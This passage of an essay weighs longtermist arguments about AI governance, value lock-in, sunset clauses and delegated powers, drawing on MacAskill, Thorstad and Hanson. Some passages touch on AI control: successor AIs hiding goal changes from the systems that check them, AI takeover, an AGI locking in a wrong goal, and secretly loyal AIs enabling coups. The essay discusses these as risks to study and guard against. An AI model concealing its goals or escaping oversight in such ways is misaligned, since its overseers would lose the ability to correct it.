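Thorstad allows for exceptions, such as a search for dangerous asteroids that the US Congress funded in the 1990s. For $70 million, it mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He counts it as an exception because extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict orbits well, and Congress already knew how to search. But whether the search did more good per dollar than saving lives now depends on how many people are still to come. Thorstad estimates a cost of $7 per future life if there will be 10^13 people, but that figure appears to leave out the 1 in 6,000 chance of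 an impact in the next century. Combining that chance with his one-in-a-million chance that an impact would kill everyone raises the cost to about $42,000, more than the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life now. With 10^15 future people, it would be $420.

AI policy does worse on Thorstad's tests because there is much less evidence about the risks, and attempts to reduce them can backfire. Donors who wanted safer AI gave OpenAI at least $30 million and may have helped pay for dangerous systems. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may have worsened relations between the two strongest military powers.

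He adds a dilemma about preventing extinction. If the risk is high, a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe may soon meet another. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, it would last only about five more centuries on average. If the risk is low, there is less to prevent. The dilemma is weaker if the danger is temporary and a civilisation that survives this century is much safer afterwards.

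Thorstad's evidence about typical actions is also a weak guide to actions that people choose because they are likely to last. A group that gains power usually tries to keep it, whereas residents of a bombed city want to rebuild. Uncertainty also matters here, as it does for r. A small chance that very large effects are more common than a bell curve implies could provide most of the expected value, though this reply again relies on unlikely outcomes.

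Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe the standard case for longtermism as one about small sets of risks and decisions. The disagreement is therefore largely over whether today's decisions about AI are among those decisions.

### Near-term work with long-term aims

Baum and Stix recommend care over today's AI institutions partly because those institutions may last. Although the work happens now, that reason is still open to the objections that effects on the distant future may fade and may be impossible to foresee.

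Fading may be less of a problem for such work, because an institution needn't last for centuries to influence an outcome that does. If an agency helped decide in its fifth year who would control very powerful AI, and that decision lasted, the agency's influence would last even if the agency closed a year later. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* gives a similar reply to the objection that nobody can forecast so far ahead. It argues that planners can aim for states that tend to persist once the world enters them, and that the world could enter some of those states soon.

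Planners still have to know which outcome is better, and starting early doesn't make that easier. Within a few years of their first plans, American officials had reversed their AI testing institute's role abroad, and European lawmakers had added general-purpose models to the AI Act. Someone who justifies an agency by its influence on the next thousand years has to make a much harder judgement.

An audit that finds a dangerous fault next year is valuable even if nobody can trace its effects any further. Whether that value is enough to justify it depends on how much weight the distant future is given. If future people count as much as present ones, the range of possible long-run effects may be so wide that no benefit in the next few years can settle whether to do the audit. People who set aside effects they can't judge can decide on near-term grounds, but then they can't cite those effects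 as a reason for the audit.

### If only the next few decades matter

Fading matters little to someone who cares only about the next thirty years. If an effect fades at 1 per cent a year, 74 per cent of it remains after thirty years. The total over that period equals 26 full years of the effect, compared with almost 30 at the slower rate of 0.01 per cent. Over an unlimited future, the slower rate gave a total a hundred times as large. On this view, tiny chances of an enormous future no longer matter either, so the charity in Tarsney's example should fund the health programme.

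Someone who plans only thirty years ahead still has good reason to care whether an AI law is hard to repeal, because a law that lasts twenty years has a much larger effect than one that lasts two. But they have no reason to make large sacrifices now for the sake of the year 3000.

Over a few decades, cluelessness is less severe but doesn't disappear. Tarsney notes that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within five years but stayed above it. It is still hard to predict whether licensing would concentrate power by 2050. However, people can check some of their predictions in that time and change the rules. For example, New York and California set different deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, so legislators may be able to compare the results within a few years.

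## The case for planning over long horizons

Comparing two states' deadlines for reporting AI incidents is useful only if legislators can still change the deadlines afterwards. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people could lose much of their ability to change course this century, because advanced AI may enable whoever is in power to keep it. Some effects of today's choices would then last indefinitely, and later generations might be unable to correct them.

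### Why history may be a poor guide

A long period of change doesn't show that change will continue. Hardly anything has stayed fixed so far: empires fall, religions split, and each generation drops some of its parents' beliefs. MacAskill compares this history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

The roulette wheel analogy shows only that settling down is possible. MacAskill argues that it is likely by looking at what has caused change in the past. People who wanted to control the future died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New inventions, epidemics, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could weaken nearly all of these causes within a few decades. Even invention would slow down once people had discovered almost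 everything they could, a point he calls technological maturity.

In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, calls it contentious that society is now easy to shape, that anyone can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. The glass, like the roulette wheel, is only an analogy, and the argument depends on whether the causes of change will end.

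### The conditions for persistent path-dependence

MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily never have occurred, that last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and that change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

The EU's compute threshold probably meets the first condition, but it is hard to see how the number itself could meet the second. A world government's choice between two equally good official languages might meet both, but wouldn't make the future predictably better or worse.

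Cluelessness is a problem for the third condition because people may be unable to tell which lasting effects are good. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill responds to those who think preventing extinction is the only predictable way to improve the far future. He thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of settling this part of space. If both chances are 50 per cent, the chance that nobody would replace us is only 25 per cent. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future therefore needs a view on whether the replacements would be worse.

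The same is true of an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill argues that someone who can judge that civilisation worse than a human one has little reason to refuse to compare a US-dominated future with a China-dominated one. This is a good reply to people who already work on preventing AI takeover for long-term reasons, but a thorough sceptic can refuse to make either comparison.

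MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible values spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with an even chance of each. The variance would fall by about a third if events this century moved the chance of an excellent future to either 79 or 21 per cent. Much would still be undecided in 2100, but probably no earlier century settled as much. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

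He also thinks there is more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring that humanity survives. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but the future after that is only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. He concedes that it is less clear how to improve the future, and calls that the strongest argument against his view.

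### An AGI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose definition of lock-in MacAskill prefers, describe how a set of rules could last indefinitely. In MacAskill's short version, one country or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives, and its leaders want to make their constitution permanent. They would:

1. write the constitution, in as much detail as they like;
2. align an AGI with it, so that the AGI understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it;
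3. let the AGI run the country, or build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings;
4. store copies of the AGI's weights in several places;
5. reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the AIs now enforcing the constitution still have the same goals.

People who write the constitution assume that its text can settle disputes they never imagined. Suppose it gives every person one vote, and people later learn to make digital copies of their minds. Someone with a million copies might claim a million votes. Human judges also have to fill such gaps, but their interpretations shift over generations. In this scenario, officials could instead ask the original AGI. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The AGI would give the same answer about copied minds every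 time, but that answer might be arbitrary, and a bad answer could be locked in as easily as a good one.

Alignment is probably the hardest step, because developers would have to give the AGI exactly this goal and preserve it as the AGI learned. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if developers impose a constitution on an AI under threat of modifying its weights, the AI will treat the rules as outside constraints rather than adopt them as its own values. This would matter a great deal once the AGI commanded the army, because nobody could then carry out the threat. But the argument depends on AIs responding to reasons and coming to value their own autonomy, and a government might be able to build an AI that does neither.

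Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more general doubt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as arguing that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. Hanson thinks this is too strong, because training gives at least some evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the leaders couldn't make their chosen constitution permanent. But lock-in could still happen, because an AGI with the wrong goal and control of every weapon might make that goal permanent instead.

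Enforcement requires machines to do the fighting and policing, with no substantial force outside the system. Until machines had taken over this work, human soldiers could refuse to cooperate. A rival country might keep its own army. Without a dominant power, two countries could sign a treaty for AGIs to enforce, but each would have to verify that all the other's military AIs were aligned with the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights.

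Storing copies protects the AGI against loss. If each of ten sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10^20. But all ten copies would share any flaw in the original, and a group that gained access to every site could replace them all with an edited version. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions exactly. Readers still came to understand those texts differently, but a stored AGI would preserve an interpreter along with the text.

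The final check works only if the original can judge successors that know much more than it does. A successor might hide a change in its goals, or the original might not understand the technology it had to rule on. Officials could train the original to understand the new world, but the training might change its goals, and then somebody would have to check the updated version. They could instead have each generation of AI check the next, which would be only slightly more advanced, but small errors could build up. If each check had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 checks and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

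### Other ways to hold on to power

Rulers themselves could also last longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate his personality. Copies of it, which would not age, could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine might let human rulers live indefinitely too. Over such a long life a ruler could still change his views, but MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could then choose to remain certain of his faith whatever he later learned.

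Rulers who die could still design successors who share their views. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who had been designed to approve of the regime. If moral views improve mainly because each generation looks at old questions afresh, even a free society would end that improvement by designing its successors to agree with it.

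Values could also become locked in without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study how social norms change among people who often use AI. They warn that lock-in could occur if developers don't adapt their AIs as norms change.

Concentrated power would make all of this easier. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else. A world dictator would face no foreign rivals and could avoid anyone who disagreed, but might later give up power, so a dictatorship wouldn't completely determine the future. MacAskill also thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more sadistic and psychopathic than average.

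Space settlement could preserve a division of power among several groups. Star systems might be much easier to hold than to conquer, because an invading fleet would have to cross many light years, probably in full view, and a dust cloud around the system could destroy ships travelling near the speed of light. Whoever acquired a star first, whether by arriving early, winning an auction or signing a treaty, might therefore keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not but isn't confident, and he notes that ideas could still spread between star systems even if their owners never changed. He also thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself, since sending small craft to every star in the galaxy would probably take no more than the energy the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

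### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime might start on the path to permanent power before it had any of these tools. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make themselves secure for 10 years. They spend those years developing ways to stay secure for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medical progress raised their life expectancy faster than they aged.

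Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and that the first stage lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Ten stages last 10,230 years, and the regime's chance of surviving them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With more stages, that chance tends to zero. But if the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

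The table adds a regime that gains nothing from its time in power and has a 1 per cent chance of falling every year.

| Risk of losing power | Survives 70 years (3 stages) | Survives 10,230 years (10 stages) | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every year | 49% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% in every stage | 73% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% in the first stage, then halving | 83% | 81% | 81% |

MacAskill explains in a footnote that, in general, a regime can last indefinitely only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future time. This requires the risk to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the number of years in power. A regime with a 10 per cent risk in every stage fails this condition because, although its stages get longer and longer, its yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slightly too slow.

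But persistent path-dependence doesn't require a regime to last forever. If the regime has a 10 per cent risk of falling in every stage, it has a 17 per cent chance of getting through 17 stages, which take about 1.3 million years. It is certain to fall eventually, but its average lifespan is infinite because each stage is twice as long as the last and only 10 per cent less likely to be completed. On these numbers, a regime could meet MacAskill's condition about persistence without reaching escape velocity.

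Evidence from existing institutions gives little support for a risk that falls this fast. *The mortality of companies* cites research which found that the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the yearly risk were constant. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* cites a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues which found that premodern states became more fragile as they aged. The record of US federal agencies is more ambiguous, since their risk of closure fell after about five years.

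None of these firms, states or agencies had AGI, so their histories can't prove MacAskill wrong. Someone who gave his pattern of halving risks a 10 per cent chance, and a constant risk of 1 per cent a year a 90 per cent chance, would still have to give the regime an 8 per cent chance of lasting 10,230 years. Almost all of that 8 per cent comes from the halving pattern, even though it is the less likely one, as with the uncertain rate of fading in Tarsney's model.

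### What this implies for policy now

If a group that is secure in power for ten years can use that time to make its power permanent, it matters greatly who is in power when the first of these tools arrives. Laws, alliances and companies from the years before AGI will help determine who that is. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone can build an AGI that enforces a constitution, and that a group might already be able to reach escape velocity.

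He thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have shaped the distant future. The liberal values they wrote into it have survived, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligent AI first and has AGIs enforce institutions built on those values, the values could last as long as civilisation does.

To affect the distant future in this way, a law only has to last until the first such tools arrive. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of his essay, MacAskill puts the chance at more than 1 in 3 that an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years. In the interpolated figures for American referendums, a policy that narrowly passed is 70 percentage points more likely to be in force ten years later than one that narrowly failed. If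 AI laws persist in the same way, passing one adds at least 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23 percentage points, to the chance that an explosion begins within ten years and the law is in force when it does.

Few laws would make much difference at that point. The most useful might be those that affect who can seize power. MacAskill cites an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry that developers could make AIs loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, or that a small group could have sole access to the most dangerous systems. A government could reduce these risks by buying its military AI systems from several suppliers and requiring the systems to refuse illegal orders.

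MacAskill warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or harmful. For example, democracies could speed up their AI development to stay ahead of autocracies. That might prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world, but it could also intensify an arms race. And if it left one democracy dominant, he thinks that country might become autocratic once its leaders no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

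If MacAskill is right, a person who cares about the next million years should work mostly on the next few decades, much as Baum and Stix recommend, but give priority to whatever affects who controls AI. That could include little-known rules about military purchasing.

### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson agreed that the future matters a great deal but thought the book confused two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values could take over the world, or many groups could compete until the values that best helped them survive and spread became the most common.

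Early choices might have no lasting effect if groups compete, because competition could favour the same values from almost any starting point. The result would then be stable but not path-dependent, like Page's urn in which one colour always dominates in the end. MacAskill's case for acting early is therefore strongest if one group takes over, or if the first groups to claim territory can defend it forever.

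Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. People can copy software indefinitely, but it changes too and eventually decays. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet they have always had to compete. He concludes that MacAskill needs a scenario in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, which Hanson considers unlikely.

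MacAskill answered part of this in an essay three years later. In his account, values stay fixed because officials keep checking new AIs against a stored original, and the dominant power can be a country or an alliance that pulls ahead over several years. Treaties and defended star systems could also keep values fixed without a single winner. But his reply relies heavily on alignment, where Hanson's doubts about fixed values are hardest to dismiss.

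In *Will World Government Rot?* Hanson suggests that legal systems age in a similar way to large pieces of software. As programmers add features, a program's parts come to depend on one another and each further change takes more work, until people discard it and write a new one. The Roman emperor Justinian showed, however, that a ruler can simplify a legal system and restore some of its flexibility. A world government might also decay, and it would have no competitor to replace it.

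A stored copy of an AGI wouldn't decay in this sense, but the courts, armies and newer AIs that relied on it could. The regime might survive by periodically rebuilding them from scratch and testing the new system against the original. That would be hardest in the early decades, when technology was changing fastest and each rebuild could introduce errors or give rebels an opening. If the regime reached technological maturity, it would have far less to adapt to. Rot is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a regime would reach escape velocity than to doubt that it could stay in power afterwards.

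Hanson also points out that any power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This rules out a regime that lasts forever, but a billion years would be long enough for almost any purpose.

He later accepted part of the worry, saying in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying scenario, a world government that is competent but has bad goals. He thinks today's forms of government couldn't manage a whole world for long. He fears a world government run by futarchy, his own proposal for a system in which people choose the goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goals were to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might be very good at stopping rivals. Capable AI officials could make a government just as competent, so the remaining disagreement is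 largely about whether AIs can keep fixed goals and how quickly power could become concentrated.

In 2025 Hanson questioned another assumption, that people can influence AI only at the start. He was replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, but the point applies to MacAskill too. People might have a long period in which to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like. Later generations could then correct many of today's mistakes, and there would be less reason to make sacrifices now to get things right the first time.

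### Whether the cure could cause the disease

Measures to prevent lock-in could produce it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill described a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to stop a more complete lock-in of values. He hoped humanity would spend a long time debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce all this would be well placed to take over. He guesses that values would become uniform much faster under a central regulator than through competition.

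Escape velocity makes the objection stronger. During an intelligence explosion, governments would have good reasons to want emergency powers, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons. The surveillance they built for this could also keep them in office. MacAskill himself notes that, whatever people value, holding power helps them protect it, and that giving up power can seem reckless to anyone who fears fascists might take over later. A government could therefore entrench itself while believing it was preventing someone worse from doing so.

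MacAskill's more recent proposals are mostly meant to spread power out. They include oversight of military AI by several branches of government, an international project to build AGI so that no single country dominates, and limits on claiming resources in space. But the international project could itself become the dominant power, and someone would have to enforce the limits in space.

Doing nothing is also risky, because without restrictions the first country or company to pull far ahead could entrench itself, with no international body to stop it. Hanson's objection is therefore most useful as a test of particular proposals. A rule that requires several suppliers of military AI passes easily, while a world authority with its own army and no rivals does not.

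Temporary controls are harder to judge. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the leading country could pause AI development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time to think. MacAskill, who wrote the piece, presents this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, and in both cases each short period makes a longer one possible. If the officials who gain power from the pause can also extend it on their own, a one-month pause could lead to permanent control. The risk is much smaller if an extension requires the consent of people who would be glad to see the pause end.

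## How to act early and still be able to change course

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

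In 2021, when few companies had a general-purpose AI model to defend, the European Commission proposed no rules for such models. By the time the need for rules was clear, three of the largest member states opposed binding ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns both that Europe's AI rules may be premature and could commit institutions to the wrong path, and that the chance to shape AI is disappearing.

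The dilemma is milder in some fields than in others. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds that governments manage new technologies fairly well when the harm is familiar, as when a new kind of factory emits a known pollutant. They also do well when engineers can build in several layers of precaution, as in civil aviation, and when the danger comes from research that funders can halt. In the 1970s, for example, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the risks, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules.

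Parson counts AI among the hard cases because the term covers many technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. But some of AI's risks are familiar. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network can exploit the same flaws as a human attacker, so officials don't need years of experience to see why developers should contain it.

Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When this cost is unknown, he recommended options with low fixed costs, and many small units rather than a few very large ones, even if the large ones are more efficient. By this standard, a duty to report incidents is a safer first step than a large licensing agency.

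### Waiting is also a choice

Langdon Winner argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986) that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix those early choices in place, much as a founding law does.

One of Winner's examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner doesn't think anyone planned either outcome.

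A government that makes no rules for AI leaves the choices to the companies developing it. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, cites a finding that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024. Kim argues that if governments don't choose a direction, "the momentum of whoever is already moving" will set it. Kim proposes governing AI the way governments regulated genetically modified crops in the 1990s. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without trying to compete with the biotechnology companies.

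Winner probably exaggerates how completely the early freedom disappears. Engineers later added electronic sorters to the tomato harvester, and Winner says this changed the machine's effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. Disabled people's campaigns in the 1970s led to the redesign of many buses, buildings and pavements. People could still change these things, but doing so cost much more than designing them differently at the start would have.

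Acting early doesn't guarantee that the public makes the choice. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, in which most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify everyone a technology would affect or how to give them real influence.

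### What the power to repeal is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when a government should act and when it should wait. It is considering a rule that has a 60 per cent chance of suiting the way AI develops, in which case the rule does 10 units of good. Otherwise it does 10 units of harm. The government can:

- adopt the rule permanently, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- wait until it knows whether the rule is suitable and adopt it only if so, which is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 if the delay costs 3 units;
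- adopt the rule now and repeal it if it proves unsuitable, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 if repeal limits the harm to 2 units.

The last option is best if repeal is certain. If a bad rule is repealed with probability q, adopting now is worth 2 + 3.2q, which is better than waiting only if q is above about 69 per cent.

Ordinary legislation may not be easy to undo. About four-fifths of the narrowly passed American state policies were still in force after a century, though many of these were presumably not mistakes.

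Waiting is also risky, because the government may be unable to act later. In Callander's model, for instance, the industry can become strong enough to block a rule before officials know they need it. The table shows how this risk changes the comparison.

| Chance that the government can still act later | Value of waiting | Chance of repeal above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 69% |
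| 80% | 3.4 | 43% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 16% |
| 40% | 1.7 | Even a permanent rule is better |

The chances of passing a rule later and of repealing it both depend on who dislikes it. If powerful companies dislike the rule, they will try to block it later but would help to repeal it, which favours acting now. If the rule protects those companies from competitors, they would support it at any time and defend it once it existed, so the government loses little by waiting.

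The government may also learn less by waiting than the example assumes, because some evidence about a rule appears only once the rule is in force. For example, a duty to report AI incidents produces the reports that show whether it was worthwhile.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The law's opponents then only have to block renewal, instead of winning a vote to repeal it.

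The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-known test of expiry dates in law. Congress passed it in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then made most of those powers permanent and kept renewing others, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records. In 2013 journalists revealed that the National Security Agency had used section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later Congress let the power lapse for a day, then restored it with new limits.

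Section 215, an emergency power, expired on 15 March 2020 after more than 18 years, because the House and Senate couldn't agree on wider reforms, according to the digital rights group EFF. The leak probably did more than the sunset clause to bring about the 2015 limits, but the clause forced Congress to vote soon after the leak.

An expiry date also gives a minority something to bargain with. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In April 2026 the House rejected five-year and 18-month renewals, and Congress extended the power for less than two weeks (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). It then added 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden used the second deadline to secure the declassification of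 a secret court opinion (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026).

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of the Israeli parliament had expired, although critics often say that such laws never end. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.5 per cent of legislation in the first parliament to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. However, the study found little sign that legislators were using them to experiment and learn. Some of the expired laws may have dealt with problems that went away.

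Evidence from elsewhere is limited. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, noted a substantial lack of research on how sunset and review clauses work in practice. In American states, Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found the most consistent gains where the clauses applied to whole agencies, though the gains varied a lot between states. They conclude that sunset clauses work when legislators believe the law could lapse and must actively decide to renew it; otherwise the dates become symbolic.

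Temporary laws can also make bad rules easier to introduce. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Israelis about letting security officers use physical force in interrogations. When the policy was new, 59 per cent approved it, but when it was already in force and about to expire, 75 per cent approved extending it. Whether the policy had been in force for six months or five years made no significant difference.

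In another of their experiments, people chose between rejecting the policy, approving it temporarily and approving it permanently. Only 17.5 per cent chose permanent approval, while 43.8 per cent chose a temporary version, usually the shortest on offer. A government could therefore win approval for a temporary measure as a compromise, then renew it once people were used to it. The participants weren't legislators, and some may have taken the proposed extension as a sign that the policy had worked. Still, in case studies of counterterrorism laws, legislators often extended the laws without further debate.

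A sunset clause can end a good law as well as a bad one, which makes planning harder for everyone the law affects. In the numerical example, suppose the clause always ends a bad rule but may end a good one after it has done only 4 of its 10 units of good. Adopting the rule now is worse than waiting if a good rule has more than about a 28 per cent chance of lapsing. Companies may also put off buying equipment or hiring staff to comply with a law they expect to lapse.

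Each expiry date also gives lobbyists another chance, because a company that lost the original vote can win later by persuading one chamber to do nothing. Legislators gain influence as well. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews as a way for legislatures to bargain with state agencies, which special interests also try to influence.

### Review dates and delegated powers

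A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. Companies can plan more confidently than under a sunset clause, but an outdated rule is more likely to survive.

The time between reviews matters a great deal for AI. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold difference between the European and American compute thresholds equals 17 to 20 months of growth. If officials reviewed a threshold every four years, training runs would grow 256- to 625-fold between reviews.

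Delegated powers allow faster changes, because officials can change a number without a new law. Parson thinks governments will need more of these powers, since they will have to control some technologies before they understand them, then tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. But delegation moves decisions from elected legislators to experts, and Parson accepts that this raises serious questions about accountability and legitimacy.

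Experts can be wrong for a long time. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem". Kehoe was the main authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose work dominated the field and led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Officials could set a mistaken compute threshold in a similar way if they relied on a few specialists, especially specialists who depended on AI companies for money or data.

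Delegation also moves lobbying from parliament to an agency, where fewer journalists and campaigners follow what happens. And it leaves a company planning a training run for next year unsure which rules will apply. A notice period reduces this uncertainty, but it also gives companies time to finish training before the rules change.

A delegated power is of little use if officials don't use it, and the European Commission had no deadline for updating its compute threshold. Legislators could combine the power with a deadline by requiring officials to publish a new number, or their reasons for keeping the old one, every year. They could go further and make the threshold rise automatically, by a set formula, unless officials objected. Companies could then predict the threshold years ahead, but it might rise too far if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

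### Regulatory experiments

Governments can also try a rule on a small scale first. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that officials should treat AI policies as hypotheses to test and revise, partly because companies adapt to every rule. For instance, a law that puts heavier duties on one category of system encourages developers to design systems that fall just outside that category.

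Officials can learn from a trial only if they have something to compare it with and decide beforehand what would count as failure. This is feasible for rules about using AI. A government could require 200 hospitals to have a doctor check every AI diagnosis, then compare their results with those of 200 hospitals without the rule. It is much harder for rules about developing the most powerful models, because only a handful of companies make them. If two companies followed a rule and three did not, almost any difference between the groups could have another cause.

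Experiments leave companies unsure what the final rule will be, and competitors may face different duties in the meantime. Companies that take part also get to know the officials running the experiments and can use that access to shape the final rule. One safeguard is to have people outside the agency and the companies judge the results.

### MacAskill's proposals for temporary commitments

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years, because he fears that AI could enforce an agreement indefinitely. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years.

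MacAskill's main example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He recommends the same approach where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on legal rights for AIs or how to govern a project to build AGI.

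Twenty years could be far too long if AI advances quickly. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation. That would tie the law's duration to the pace of AI. But someone would have to measure the total, and the companies that owned the most computers could make the law expire sooner by using them more.

He also wants to delay irreversible decisions, and space is his clearest case. The Sun gives out roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that was briefly ahead in technology could use this energy to outgrow all its rivals without a war. Claims to other star systems might last even longer. Governments could agree to restrict large-scale mining and settlement in space, either now or once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

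MacAskill thinks such rules could be easy to pass today because hardly anyone expects to need them. For example, a new treaty or national law could require international agreement for any claim to property outside the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how casually drafters can treat something that later becomes important. It repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies contain vastly more resources.

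A rule that passes because nobody cares about it may not survive once people start to care. A company about to launch the first mining fleet, for example, would have a strong reason to get the rule changed. But it would have to persuade governments to abandon an existing agreement, which is probably harder than taking advantage of not having one.

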